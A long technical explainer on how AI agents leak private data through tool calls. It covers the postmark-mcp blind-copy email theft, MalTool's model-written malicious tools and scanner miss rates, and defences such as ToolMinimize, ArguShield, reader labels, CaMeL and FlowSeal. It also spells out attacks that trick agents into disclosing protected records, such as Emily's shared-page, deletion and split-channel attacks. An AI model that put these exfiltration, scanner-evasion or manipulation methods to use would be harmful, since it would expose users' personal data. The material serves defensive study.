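Every tool receives the arguments of the calls made to it. The tool's author defines these arguments, and the model fills them in. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes how this works for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people adapt to a particular task and can connect to outside services through "actions". Each action's specification lists the fields of a request and so determines which data goes to the service.

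A narrow field limits what the model can send. If `track_parcel` accepts only a 12-digit number, the customer's name and complaint don't fit. If the courier adds an optional text field called `notes`, the model might write there that the kettle arrived cracked and the customer wants £38 back. The courier then learns about the complaint, which it didn't need to know to find the parcel. Passing a tool more personal or confidential data than its task requires is called over-disclosure.

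Such fields are common. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a study of GPT actions, *From Conventional Web Privacy to Agentic Disclosure* (Shahriar Shayesteh and Shomir Wilson, 2026), in which 36.9% of 2,344 specifications had at least one weakly constrained free-text field, such as `query`, `notes` or `context`. These fields give a model room to send too much, but the figure doesn't measure how often that happens. A search tool can't work without a free-text query, and many services probably ignore anything they don't need.

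Fu and Fu measured what models put into such fields. They gave four models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, each with a user's request, private background information and a tool definition. For a hotel booking, a model might add the user's phone number, home address and passport number from a stored profile. The models completed 96% of the tasks but also sent roughly 80% of the values they should have withheld or asked the user about first. The tasks included optional fields that made over-disclosure likely, so the rate in everyday use may be lower.

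The result was similar with tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers, including Shopify's and GitHub's. In 24 of the 26 scenarios, the server received at least one private value without authorisation. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that 81% to 88% of calls in a smaller test contained an unnecessary private item.

These tools collected data unintentionally, so a tool author who wants customers' data may only need to add a field called `context` and wait for agents to fill it in. A reviewer could spot a field description that tells the agent to paste in the whole conversation. A field name without that instruction looks innocent, but agents may still put much of the same data in the field.

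### What a package can reach by itself

Unless the shop isolates the `send_email` package, it can open the same files as the agent, including data the agent never passes to it. One target Hu and colleagues list is the agent's memory, which holds users' preferences and summaries of earlier conversations. When the agent calls the package to send one customer's refund confirmation, the package can also read about every other customer in that memory.

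Stolen credentials can give the thief access to data stored outside the machine. With the key to the shop's order database, the package's author could query the database directly. Those queries wouldn't pass through the agent, so a mediator that checks the agent's tool calls couldn't block them. The author could keep querying the database even after the shop deleted the package, until the shop replaced the key.

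Legitimate packages may also need to read credentials. An email tool needs a key for the email service and may load it from the same `.env` file that holds the shop's other keys, so opening this file is weak evidence of theft.

### How the data leaves

A package that connects to the attacker's server may attract attention. If it instead saves a copy of the data it collects in a local file, and another malicious tool sends the file later, the package itself never contacts the attacker.

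A package can also hide the copy inside a request it is supposed to make. For example, an email tool can blind-copy the tool's author. The shop's machine then contacts only the email service, as the shop expects.

A remote service doesn't need any of these routes, because the shop's call already sends it the data. The courier could start copying that data at any time without changing anything on the shop's machine.

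| | Package on the shop's machine | Service on the courier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data within its reach | Arguments, plus any files, memory and credentials that it can open | Arguments, plus the time and origin of each call |
| How the data gets out | A network connection, a file for later collection, or an addition to a legitimate request | The call itself delivers it |
| What the shop can inspect | The code, and the package's activity on the machine | Its own requests and the replies |
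| When the behaviour can change | When the shop installs a new version, or earlier if the package downloads code or has a hidden trigger | At any time |
| What the shop can do after discovering misuse | Remove the package and replace the exposed keys | Stop calling the service, but the courier still has the data |

A tool installed as a package can usually steal more data than a remote service, but a remote service is harder to check. Running the package in isolation can reduce how much it steals. Isolation doesn't limit what a remote service does with the data it receives, such as a parcel number sent to a courier.

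### The honest-but-curious operator

A service can misuse data without containing any malicious code. In cryptography, an honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. An honest-but-curious tool operator does its job correctly but keeps and combines the data it is sent. "Operator" here means the company that runs the tool's service, such as the courier, not the shop that deploys the agent.

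Suppose the courier saves every `track_parcel` request, including the notes. A single request reveals little, and each shop sends only a few details about its own orders. But if hundreds of shops use the courier, it can match their requests by delivery address and learn what a household buys, which purchases it complains about, and when nobody is home to accept a parcel.

The shop can't detect this from the courier's replies, which are all correct. Inspecting the courier's software might not reveal it either, because companies also keep logs for billing and fixing faults, and the difference is in how the courier later uses them. A contract can forbid profiling, but the shop would need an audit or a whistleblower to discover a breach. Even if the courier never looks at the logs, a hacker could steal them or a new owner could use them.

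### Why the agent notices nothing

An agent can react only to what it receives. Suppose an honest tool *f* takes the arguments *x* and returns *f*(*x*). A malicious version *g* returns the same output but also sends *x* to the attacker, so that

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

The model reads the same input with *f* as with *g*, so it has no basis for behaving differently. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because the information that distinguishes the two never enters its conversation.

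The agent might discover the extra copy another way if it could read the package's source code or the email service's delivery log. The theft might also delay the reply, although an ordinary network problem could cause the same delay. A support agent would normally have no reason to investigate a tool that worked.

Prompt injection filters also have nothing to detect, because the tool's description can be accurate and it returns an ordinary result such as "email sent".

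### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, a package for sending email stole data in this way. Postmark is a service that companies use to send messages such as receipts and password resets. It had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, a public directory from which developers install packages. Somebody else published one there under the name `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the author had copied Postmark's official code. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

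Versions of postmark-mcp up to 1.0.15 sent email as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that put the package author's address in the blind-copy field of outgoing messages. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of version 1.0.18, the last one Snyk recorded, so we can follow an email through it.

The agent provides a recipient, a subject and the text, and can add attachments. The tool has no argument for a blind copy, so a mediator would receive an ordinary request to email the right customer. The package then adds its author's address as a blind copy and passes the message to Postmark's genuine service. When Postmark accepts the message, the package returns a confirmation to the agent that lists only the intended recipient. The customer and the package's author both receive the email with any attachments.

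Postmark's servers delivered that copy, so the package didn't need to contact the author's own server. The evidence was in the email logs, and Koi, Snyk and Postmark all advised users to check them.

Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but the published code adds no blind copy to emails based on stored templates, which a separate function handles. The package also holds the user's Postmark key, but nothing in the code sends the key to the author. An attacker could have taken much more with the same access.

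#### How long the package was clean

Koi described a trusted tool that had become part of developers' daily work, and warned that a tool can stay legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The publication dates show that this package was clean for only about two days. Snyk's timeline puts the release of version 1.0.0 on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September.

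Records from the security company ReversingLabs fit this timeline. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* lists that version as 14 days old and reports no sign of tampering. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* lists the later version as 12 days old and reports malware. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so the malicious versions were available for about eight days at most.

The package therefore had little time to earn a reputation. Its name probably did more to win developers' trust, since anyone searching npm for Postmark's official server would have found a package with the same name. Waiting a few weeks before installing new packages would have protected a shop here, but wouldn't help against an author willing to wait longer.

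#### How much it stole

The added line and its effect are visible in the code. Koi also reports that it contacted the author, who didn't reply and deleted the package. But the number of stolen emails is an estimate. Koi started with 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations. It assumed each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

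Each step of this calculation is uncertain. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 total downloads, which suggests 1,500 was the count for the package's first and only full week. Some of those downloads were of clean versions, and one developer may have downloaded several versions. Dave Ferguson of ReversingLabs noted that the official project had only two stars on GitHub, a sign of little interest, and suggested the attack may have been a test. Koi named no affected organisation, so the number of stolen emails could be far lower than its estimate.

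Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from machines where people had already installed it. Those installations would keep sending blind copies until their owners uninstalled them.

### Malicious tools written by a language model

The attack in `postmark-mcp` took only one line of code. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues published MalTool, a system that uses a language model to write malicious tools, to find out what such tools could do and whether existing scanners would detect them. They defined 13 malicious behaviours in three classes.

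| What the tool attacks | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Send its arguments to a remote server; save them in a local file for later theft; send local files to a remote server; search for credentials; use stolen credentials |
| Integrity | Plant false records in the agent's memory or knowledge base; delete files; delete database records; download an attacker's program |
| Availability | Overload the processor; overload the graphics processor; delay replies; encrypt the agent's files |

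MalTool uses a model to write a tool with one of these behaviours, then runs the tool in a controlled environment with fake data. To test whether the tool steals its arguments, for example, MalTool checks that a test server receives exactly the data the tool was given. If the tool fails the test, the model tries again.

MalTool also rejects tools that are too similar to earlier ones, since a scanner that recognised one could then recognise them all. It breaks each program into structural fragments, such as a condition with the steps inside it, and ignores the names of variables. If *A<sub>s</sub>* and *B<sub>s</sub>* are the numbers of times that fragment *s* appears in two programs, their similarity is

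*J*(*A*, *B*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> min(*A<sub>s</sub>*, *B<sub>s</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max(*A<sub>s</sub>*, *B<sub>s</sub>*).

If two programs each have ten distinct fragments and share seven of them, their similarity is 7/13, or about 0.54. MalTool rejects a new tool if its similarity to any earlier tool with the same behaviour exceeds 0.7.

Hu and colleagues generated 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in total. Most of their experiments used open-weight models with the safety training removed, but MalTool also produced working tools for every behaviour with the original models, whose safety training was intact, and with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. With the last four, a successful tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents on average.

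Hu and colleagues then hid malicious code inside real tools. They collected 10,573 tools from three public directories, inserted one malicious function into each of 5,727, and kept the other 4,846 as harmless examples. They placed the new code near the start of each tool, before any branch that could skip it, so it ran on every call. To steal arguments, the code reused the data that the tool already received. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them carried out the attack while still doing their advertised job.

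### How well scanners detected them

Hu and colleagues tested six scanners. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three use language models to examine agent tools specifically. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of altered tools that each scanner missed for each of four kinds of data theft. The last column gives the percentage of harmless code repositories that each scanner wrongly flagged, calculated from the paper's results for 11 categories of tools.

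| Scanner | Sends arguments to a server | Saves arguments in a file | Sends local files | Searches for credentials | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Bandit | 16.8 | 23.6 | 12.7 | 5.2 | 62.8 |
| Semgrep | 62.6 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 17.3 |
| Tencent A.I.G | 46.9 | 72.8 | 49.0 | 66.9 | 37.7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 13.6 | 9.5 | 20.0 | 90.0 | 0.6 |
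| AntGroup MCPScan | 66.0 | 68.9 | 35.8 | 71.0 | 36.1 |
| Flagged by any of the six | 9.3 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 65.6 |

VirusTotal raised no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. Bandit caught most of the thefts, but it also flagged 62.8% of the harmless repositories, so some of its detections were probably triggered by the tools' original code. When Hu and colleagues tested Bandit on the malicious functions alone, it missed 50% of those that sent arguments to a server, compared with 16.8% when the same kind of function was inside a real tool. All six scanners together caught more than 90% of these thefts, but rejecting every flagged tool would also exclude about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

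Hu and colleagues' conclusion that existing scanners fail to detect malicious tools reliably is true of the 13 behaviours taken together, but too harsh for the theft of arguments and files. Cisco's scanner caught between 80% and 90.5% of the altered tools that sent or saved arguments or files, and it flagged only seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories. It did much worse on other behaviours, missing 90% of the tools that searched for credentials and all of those that planted false records in the agent's memory.

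Whether a scanner detects malicious code also depends on the code around it. Cisco's scanner missed 99% of the standalone tools that only saved their arguments to a file, but 9.5% of the real tools with the same behaviour hidden inside. Hu and colleagues suggest that some malicious code stands out more in a real tool because it doesn't fit the tool's purpose. A program that only saves its input could be an ordinary logging tool.

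An attacker would probably evade the scanners more often than these tests suggest. MalTool checked that its tools worked and differed from one another, but it didn't use the scanners' verdicts to improve them. An attacker could scan a tool before publishing it and rewrite the code until it passed. Hu and colleagues also reused the same 100 functions for the roughly 440 altered tools in each group, so the tools varied less than those from many independent attackers would.

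These results also don't show how often the scanners would catch a tool like `postmark-mcp`. The altered tools that stole arguments sent them to a separate server, whereas `postmark-mcp` added a recipient to a legitimate email. Koi says its system flagged the package because the package's behaviour changed in version 1.0.16. Comparing versions can reveal even a single added line, but it wouldn't have revealed the theft if the blind copy had been there from the start.

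## Limiting the data that reaches a tool

The shop may never find out whether a tool is honest, but it can limit what the tool receives. Before a call goes out, the mediator can remove personal data that the tool doesn't need. It can also track who may read each value and block any call that would send a value to anyone else.

Telling a model to share less private data works better for some models than others. In the *ToolMinimize* tests, an instruction to minimise private data reduced the share of calls that contained an unnecessary private item from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama 3.3. A program outside the model can remove the data whether or not the model follows the instruction.

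### Rewriting the arguments

One such program, ToolMinimize, first searches the arguments for private data, using patterns for items such as phone numbers and a list of places that reveal something indirectly, such as a cancer hospital. It then reads the tool's definition to see which fields are required. It deletes optional fields that contain private data. For required fields, it has rules for each type of tool. For example, it gives a weather service a city instead of a street address and gives a calendar entry a neutral title. It can also round map coordinates or substitute an invented value in the right format.

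If a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, the model might send the weather service the name and full address of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. ToolMinimize replaces these with "New York, NY", which is enough for a forecast but doesn't reveal that the user may have cancer.

To measure the improvement, the paper gives each call a privacy cost:

*PC* = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*

The sum covers the private items the program finds. *S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* depends on who runs the tool, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and its street address and postcode have 3 each. The original weather call therefore scores 10, and the rewritten one scores 0.

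The live test used 307 calls from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all older models. ToolMinimize lowered the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. The reduction was 79.0% with the definitions of 25 real MCP tools.

These percentages overstate the protection because the privacy cost includes only items the program detects. With its standard patterns, the program found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%. The privacy cost also treats everything in a required field as necessary, so an email that mentioned the sender's recent job loss had a privacy cost of zero. An optional check by GPT-4o can remove such details, but it takes about 800 milliseconds per call, compared with about two for the basic program.

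Removing data can also break the task. The paper reports that all the rewritten calls in the live test were valid, but this means only that they had the right format and kept the fields marked as necessary. When the calls from 20 scenarios ran against mock services, 16 gave an equivalent result. In the other four, all map requests, ToolMinimize had removed an address the service needed. In a separate set of 20 harmless requests, ToolMinimize altered two that it should have left alone.

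ToolMinimize also relies on a definition written by the tool's author. An author who wants more data can mark a free-text field as required. The program flags a tool as suspicious if every field is marked as required, but an author could avoid the flag by leaving one field optional. The shop should therefore decide for itself which fields a tool needs. For `track_parcel`, it could have the mediator drop everything except the order number.

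### Checking each value

For each value in a call, Fu and Fu's ArguShield checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool is an appropriate recipient. It then applies fixed rules to the results and either sends the value, asks the user first, or removes it.

Suppose the agent proposes a `track_parcel` call containing the order number, the customer's phone number from her stored profile, and a note about the cracked kettle. She gave the order number in her request and the courier needs it, so ArguShield would send it. The phone number might help with a redelivery, but she hasn't offered it for that purpose, so ArguShield would hold it back and ask her. The courier can find the parcel without the note, so ArguShield would remove it.

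ArguShield looks for a value's source by comparing the value with the request, the profile and earlier tool results, allowing for differences in format. If it can't find a source, it doesn't send the value. This protects against invented details but can remove a harmless value that the model has reworded.

Fu and Fu compared ArguShield to a privacy instruction in the prompt on their 120 invented tasks. The high-risk half has stricter limits on what each tool may receive. The table shows percentages averaged over four models.

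| | No protection | Privacy instruction | ArguShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised release, standard tasks | 84 | 4 | 9 |
| Unauthorised release, high-risk tasks | 76 | 4 | 6 |
| Tasks completed, standard | 97 | 75 | 97 |
| Tasks completed, high-risk | 97 | 69 | 97 |

The instruction prevented slightly more disclosure than ArguShield did, but models given the instruction failed more than a quarter of the tasks. ArguShield's completion rate assumes that the user approves every value it asks about, and would fall to about 93% if the user refused them all. ArguShield asked about roughly one value in five, and real users might tire of the questions and approve everything.

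ArguShield also worked reasonably well outside these tasks. In the scenarios built on real MCP servers, it cut the number of servers that received unauthorised data from 24 to one. In 123 web tasks from an independent test called AgentDAM, unauthorised release fell from 75% to 13%, and the completion rate from 97% to 94%. One reason for caution is that the benchmark supplies the criteria for completing each task, which ArguShield uses to judge what the task needs. A shop would have to write its own criteria.

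ArguShield wrongly released 2% or less of the most sensitive values, including medical and financial data, but about half of low-risk details such as preferences and schedules. Those details can still reveal more about a user if a tool keeps and combines them.

### Reader labels

ToolMinimize and ArguShield both have to judge what a tool needs. A mediator can avoid much of this judgement if each value carries a reader label, a tag that lists the parties allowed to receive it. Write *R*(*x*) for the parties allowed to read *x*. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

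*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

where ∩ means the parties that appear in both lists. Anyone who receives *z* may learn something about both *x* and *y*, so they need permission to read both. A call with arguments *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*n*</sub> to a tool run by *p* may go ahead only if

*p* ∈ *R*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) for every argument *a*<sub>*i*</sub>.

In our shop, suppose the courier tracks parcels by order number. The shop and the courier may both read the number, but only the shop may read the customer's complaint. (The customer may also read both, but she makes no difference to the example.)

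| Value | Computed from | Readers | May `track_parcel` receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4417" | The shop's order record | Shop, courier | Yes |
| "The kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back" | The customer's complaint | Shop | No |
| "Order 4417: cracked kettle, refund requested" | Both | Shop | No |

The agent can look up the parcel with the order number alone. If it puts the summary in the `notes` field, the mediator blocks the call, because the summary's label, {shop, courier} ∩ {shop} = {shop}, doesn't include the courier. This check doesn't depend on detecting private content, and the label stays the same even if the agent rewords the complaint, translates it or shortens it to one word.

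The decision to make a call can also reveal data. If the agent contacts the courier only when a complaint mentions damage, the courier can infer the damage even if the call contains only an order number. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan, adds the condition's label to every step that depends on the condition. The courier isn't allowed to read the complaint, so the mediator would block a call that depended on what the complaint says.

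Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program. Once the model has read the complaint, anything it writes could be influenced by it, even an order number. A cautious mediator would therefore mark everything the model wrote afterwards as readable only by the shop, and would block an ordinary parcel lookup. FORGE's event graph has a similar problem because it links each event to everything that event may have influenced. Labels are useful only if the system keeps restricted data away from the model that writes the tool calls.

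### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system designed this way. It uses one model to plan and a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. This split is based on an idea that Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed in 2023. The planning model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name without reading them, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

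This stops hostile text from choosing the agent's next action, but the text can still corrupt the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one step at a time and keeps labels on every value. The planning model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. For our shop, an employee might ask the agent to find out what happened to order 4417, which has a complaint on file. The plan could look like this:

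```
order  = find_order(4417)
status = track_parcel(order.number)
gist   = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise", order.complaint)
reply  = track_parcel(order.number, notes=gist)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before anyone looks up the order. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the parts of the order record. It allows the second line because the courier may read the order number. On the third line, the quarantined model reads the complaint and returns a summary, which gets the complaint's label. The interpreter then blocks the fourth line because the courier may not read the summary. The order number remains usable because the interpreter passes it straight from the record to the tool, so no model that has read the complaint can influence it.

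If the customer typed the complaint into the chat herself, the planning model would read it as part of the request. The shop would then also need to label text that the planning model writes into the plan.

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL keeps two kinds of label. Readers lists who may see a value, and Sources records where it came from. For example, the user and the invited guests may read a calendar event, but the event's description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it. Each tool has a policy, a short Python function that checks the labels on the tool's arguments and allows or denies the call. The shop would have to write such a policy to enforce the rule that the courier must be allowed to read every argument.

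Willison points out that this design also benefits privacy, because the company that runs the planning model sees the user's request but not the results of tool calls. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own machine could do it.

An interpreter protects data only if it tracks labels correctly. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports several errors in CaMeL's tracking. In one, CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. CaMeL also missed information revealed by the steps a program skips. Suppose a program sets the variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as secret. The program can then send an email only when `rich` is true, so receiving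 the email tells the recipient that the balance is high.

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every operation updates the labels. They proved in Lean, a program that checks proofs, that restricted data cannot influence what an unauthorised observer sees, except by stopping a program from finishing. The proof covers the interpreter, so an agent written in LLMbda can't have CaMeL's tracking errors, though the labels people choose could still be wrong.

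### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues also measured how much useful work label checks prevent. They reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each, with its policy checks on and off, and compared it with Randori, their own agent written in LLMbda. The table shows how many of the 48 attack-free runs each agent completed.

| | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
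|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |
| Randori, exceptions allowed | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, no exceptions | – | 30 | 26 |

CaMeL completed about half as many tasks with its checks on as with them off. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, and the 95% interval for the completion rate with checks on runs from about 11% to 64%. The drop was similar for both models, though, and has a clear cause. In some tasks, the agent has to pay a bill described in a file. A strict policy has to block the payment because payments require trusted data and the file comes from an untrusted source.

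Randori did better because its model can write exceptions into the plan, such as permission to use the payment details from one file. It writes them before it reads any outside data, so an attacker can't ask for one. Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its advantage.

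The attacks in these tests were prompt injections, and CaMeL's separation of the two models stopped nearly all of them without any label checks. Attacks succeeded in five of the 622 attacked runs that finished without policy checks, and in none with the checks. The tests therefore give a reasonable idea of the drawbacks of labels but little evidence of how much they help against malicious tools, because separating the models doesn't stop a plan from sending private data to a tool.

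Strict label checks also prevented a lot of useful work in other tests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. CaMeL completed 49. The security rules blocked at least 17 of the other 48, and another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

More capable models make better plans, but a task can still conflict with a policy. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested a system called ELBA on workplace chat tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. ELBA lets the agent read data and call tools in any order but lowers the agent's privileges whenever it reads something untrusted. To simulate the worst case, the researchers made part of the agent obey every injected instruction. Label checks reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from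 16–42% to zero, but they also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### FlowSeal and attacks that confuse the model

Besides keeping data from a tool's operator, the labels can keep it from a person who uses a legitimate tool, such as a shared document, to obtain somebody else's records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies this threat. In its main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, tries to get it.

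The agent's instructions tell it to get Mark's consent whenever someone requests his information. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that don't look like requests for information:

- Emily creates a shared page of professional notes and asks the agent to fill in its section.
- Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves in place are the true ones.
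- Emily sends a message asking the agent to reply only with "completed". A separate shared page tells it to write down the details of Mark's case.

Their defence, FlowSeal, checks tool calls outside the conversation. The shop or the data's owner first registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. FlowSeal then intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows the call if the owner trusts the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a forbidden list. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". A summary of two records needs permission for both, as in the rule for reader labels.

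The researchers ran each attack three times in 105 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items that leaked. The consent instructions had limited leaks to between 1.9% and 3.0% in two earlier attacks, which used tactics such as false urgency and faked consent.

| Attack | Consent instructions only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
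| Delete the false statements | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Split the request between two channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

The instructions failed because they applied only if the model recognised a request for information. FlowSeal checks the call either way. The second model also has to be separate from the conversation. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the rival checker PrivacyChecker approved a disclosure after reading the attacker's page, which described it as part of medical treatment. The deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items with PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal.

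Shim and colleagues prove that a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the second model wrongly outputs "safe", so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. When they replaced the model with a rule that always returned "safe", the leak rate for the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. With a rule that always returned "blocked", the agent completed none of the honest tasks.

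The second model sometimes misses a protected fact that the agent has paraphrased, and it can block a harmless message that only mentions a record. In another failure, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered. Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might also split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of honest tasks that required no private data, compared with 44.7% with the consent instructions alone and 75.9% with the best of the other prompts. When the owner would have agreed to share data if asked, the agent disclosed the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, and it often did not ask for permission.

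FlowSeal also increased latency by 37%, from 5.44 to 7.45 seconds, and raised the cost of a run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents. Much of the delay came from the agent rewriting and resubmitting blocked text. This is probably acceptable for a shop's support chat, where wrongly refusing a customer is a bigger problem than a two-second wait.

Shim and colleagues assume that the tools are honest. FlowSeal checks the recipient named in a call, so it would not detect a malicious email package that added another recipient. To protect against such a package, the mediator would have to treat the package's author as a recipient too.

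### Who sets the labels

Every guarantee about labels depends on the labels being correct. Someone has to decide which types of data each tool may read, for example that the courier may read an order number but not a complaint. Willison worries about systems that expect ordinary users to do this, and says he finds security policies difficult himself. It is easier for a shop, because its staff can set the labels once for all customers, but they still have to update them whenever a tool or a database changes.

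Much of this work relies on heuristics. *GIF* (2026), which estimates how much each part of a model's input influences its output, assigns its labels this way and describes earlier systems for agents as doing the same. A simple rule might give the whole order record one label. If that label includes the courier, the complaint leaks; otherwise, the courier can't receive even the order number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to divide a model's input as an open problem.

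The shop also has to label the tools correctly. A parcel service may pass data to subcontractors, and a package on the shop's machine may send data to its author. If the shop lists only itself as the operator of `send_email` because the package runs on the shop's computer, the mediator will let the package receive everything the shop may read.

### Labels that spread

Combining values can only remove readers from a label, so over a long task more and more values become unusable outside the shop. This is known as label creep. It is worst when an agent remembers earlier work, because one complaint can restrict everything the agent writes afterwards.

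In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents without using language models. Each task was a network of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Once an agent received such data, all its later calls counted as sensitive. The researchers measured the share of calls that were sensitive, since a strict policy might block any sensitive call.

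How far the sensitive label spread depended on how the agents were connected. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, the share of sensitive calls was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when the agents were connected directly. This was because the coordinator handled the sensitive data and passed the data's label on. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. But more agents also need more connections, which adds to the monitoring work.

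The shop could apply this by using one agent for complaints and another for parcels. The parcel agent would receive only the order number, so its calls to the courier would remain unrestricted. Separate agents wouldn't help with a task that needs both kinds of data, such as telling the courier that a parcel arrived damaged. Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement of agents completely prevented label creep, and concluded that such systems also need a way to make exceptions.

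### Exceptions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds of exception. Declassification releases selected sensitive data to someone who couldn't otherwise receive it. The shop needs declassification to tell the courier about a damaged parcel. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, as Randori does with payment details.

A narrow, fixed exception is the safest way to do this. The shop could have the quarantined model read the complaint and choose between "damaged in transit" and "not damaged in transit". A program would check that the answer was one of the two, then let the courier read it. The model could still choose the wrong answer, but it couldn't include the customer's name or the rest of her message. According to Garby and colleagues, an earlier system called Fides has a similar option for answers from a short list, because such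 answers can reveal only a little. Many such answers together could still reveal a lot, so the shop should also limit how many of these questions a plan can include.

Free text is harder to limit than structured data. If the courier's claims department wants a description of the damage, a person or a program has to decide whether each description is safe to send. GIF and FlowSeal both use a language model to decide, which allows more useful work than a fixed rule but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Willison argues that even a detector with 99% accuracy is inadequate for security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Letting a model decide may be good enough to prevent accidental over-disclosure, but medical records and passwords should be protected by a fixed rule or a human reviewer.

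### Data that the tool needs

Even perfect labels can't stop a tool from receiving data it needs for its job, such as a delivery address or the text of an email. The shop has to list the tool's operator as a reader of that data, so the mediator allows the call.

The mediator can't control what a tool does with data after receiving it. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies flow checks to an agent's tools and data, but states that it does not control a recipient after delivery. Fu and Fu likewise note that ArguShield can't take back information it has released. The `postmark-mcp` package stole exactly the data that an email tool needs, so neither ArguShield nor correct reader labels would have prevented the theft.

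The shop can sometimes change the job so that the tool needs less data. For example, an email could say only that there is news about an order and link to the details on the shop's website. If the link works only after the customer logs in, a malicious package could steal her email address and the link, but not the complaint or the refund amount. If a message must contain the details, the shop has to trust the package, isolate it from the network as far as the job allows, or replace it with its own code.

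## Leaks that a check on tool calls cannot see

A mediator can approve a call to `send_email`, but the package's code then determines what happens to the customer's address and message. To catch the code secretly sending a copy elsewhere, the shop has to examine the code or control what it sends out. The shop can do neither if the tool runs on somebody else's servers. Even if a tool receives no private text, whoever controls it can learn something from which calls the agent makes, how many and when.

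### Inspecting the code before installation

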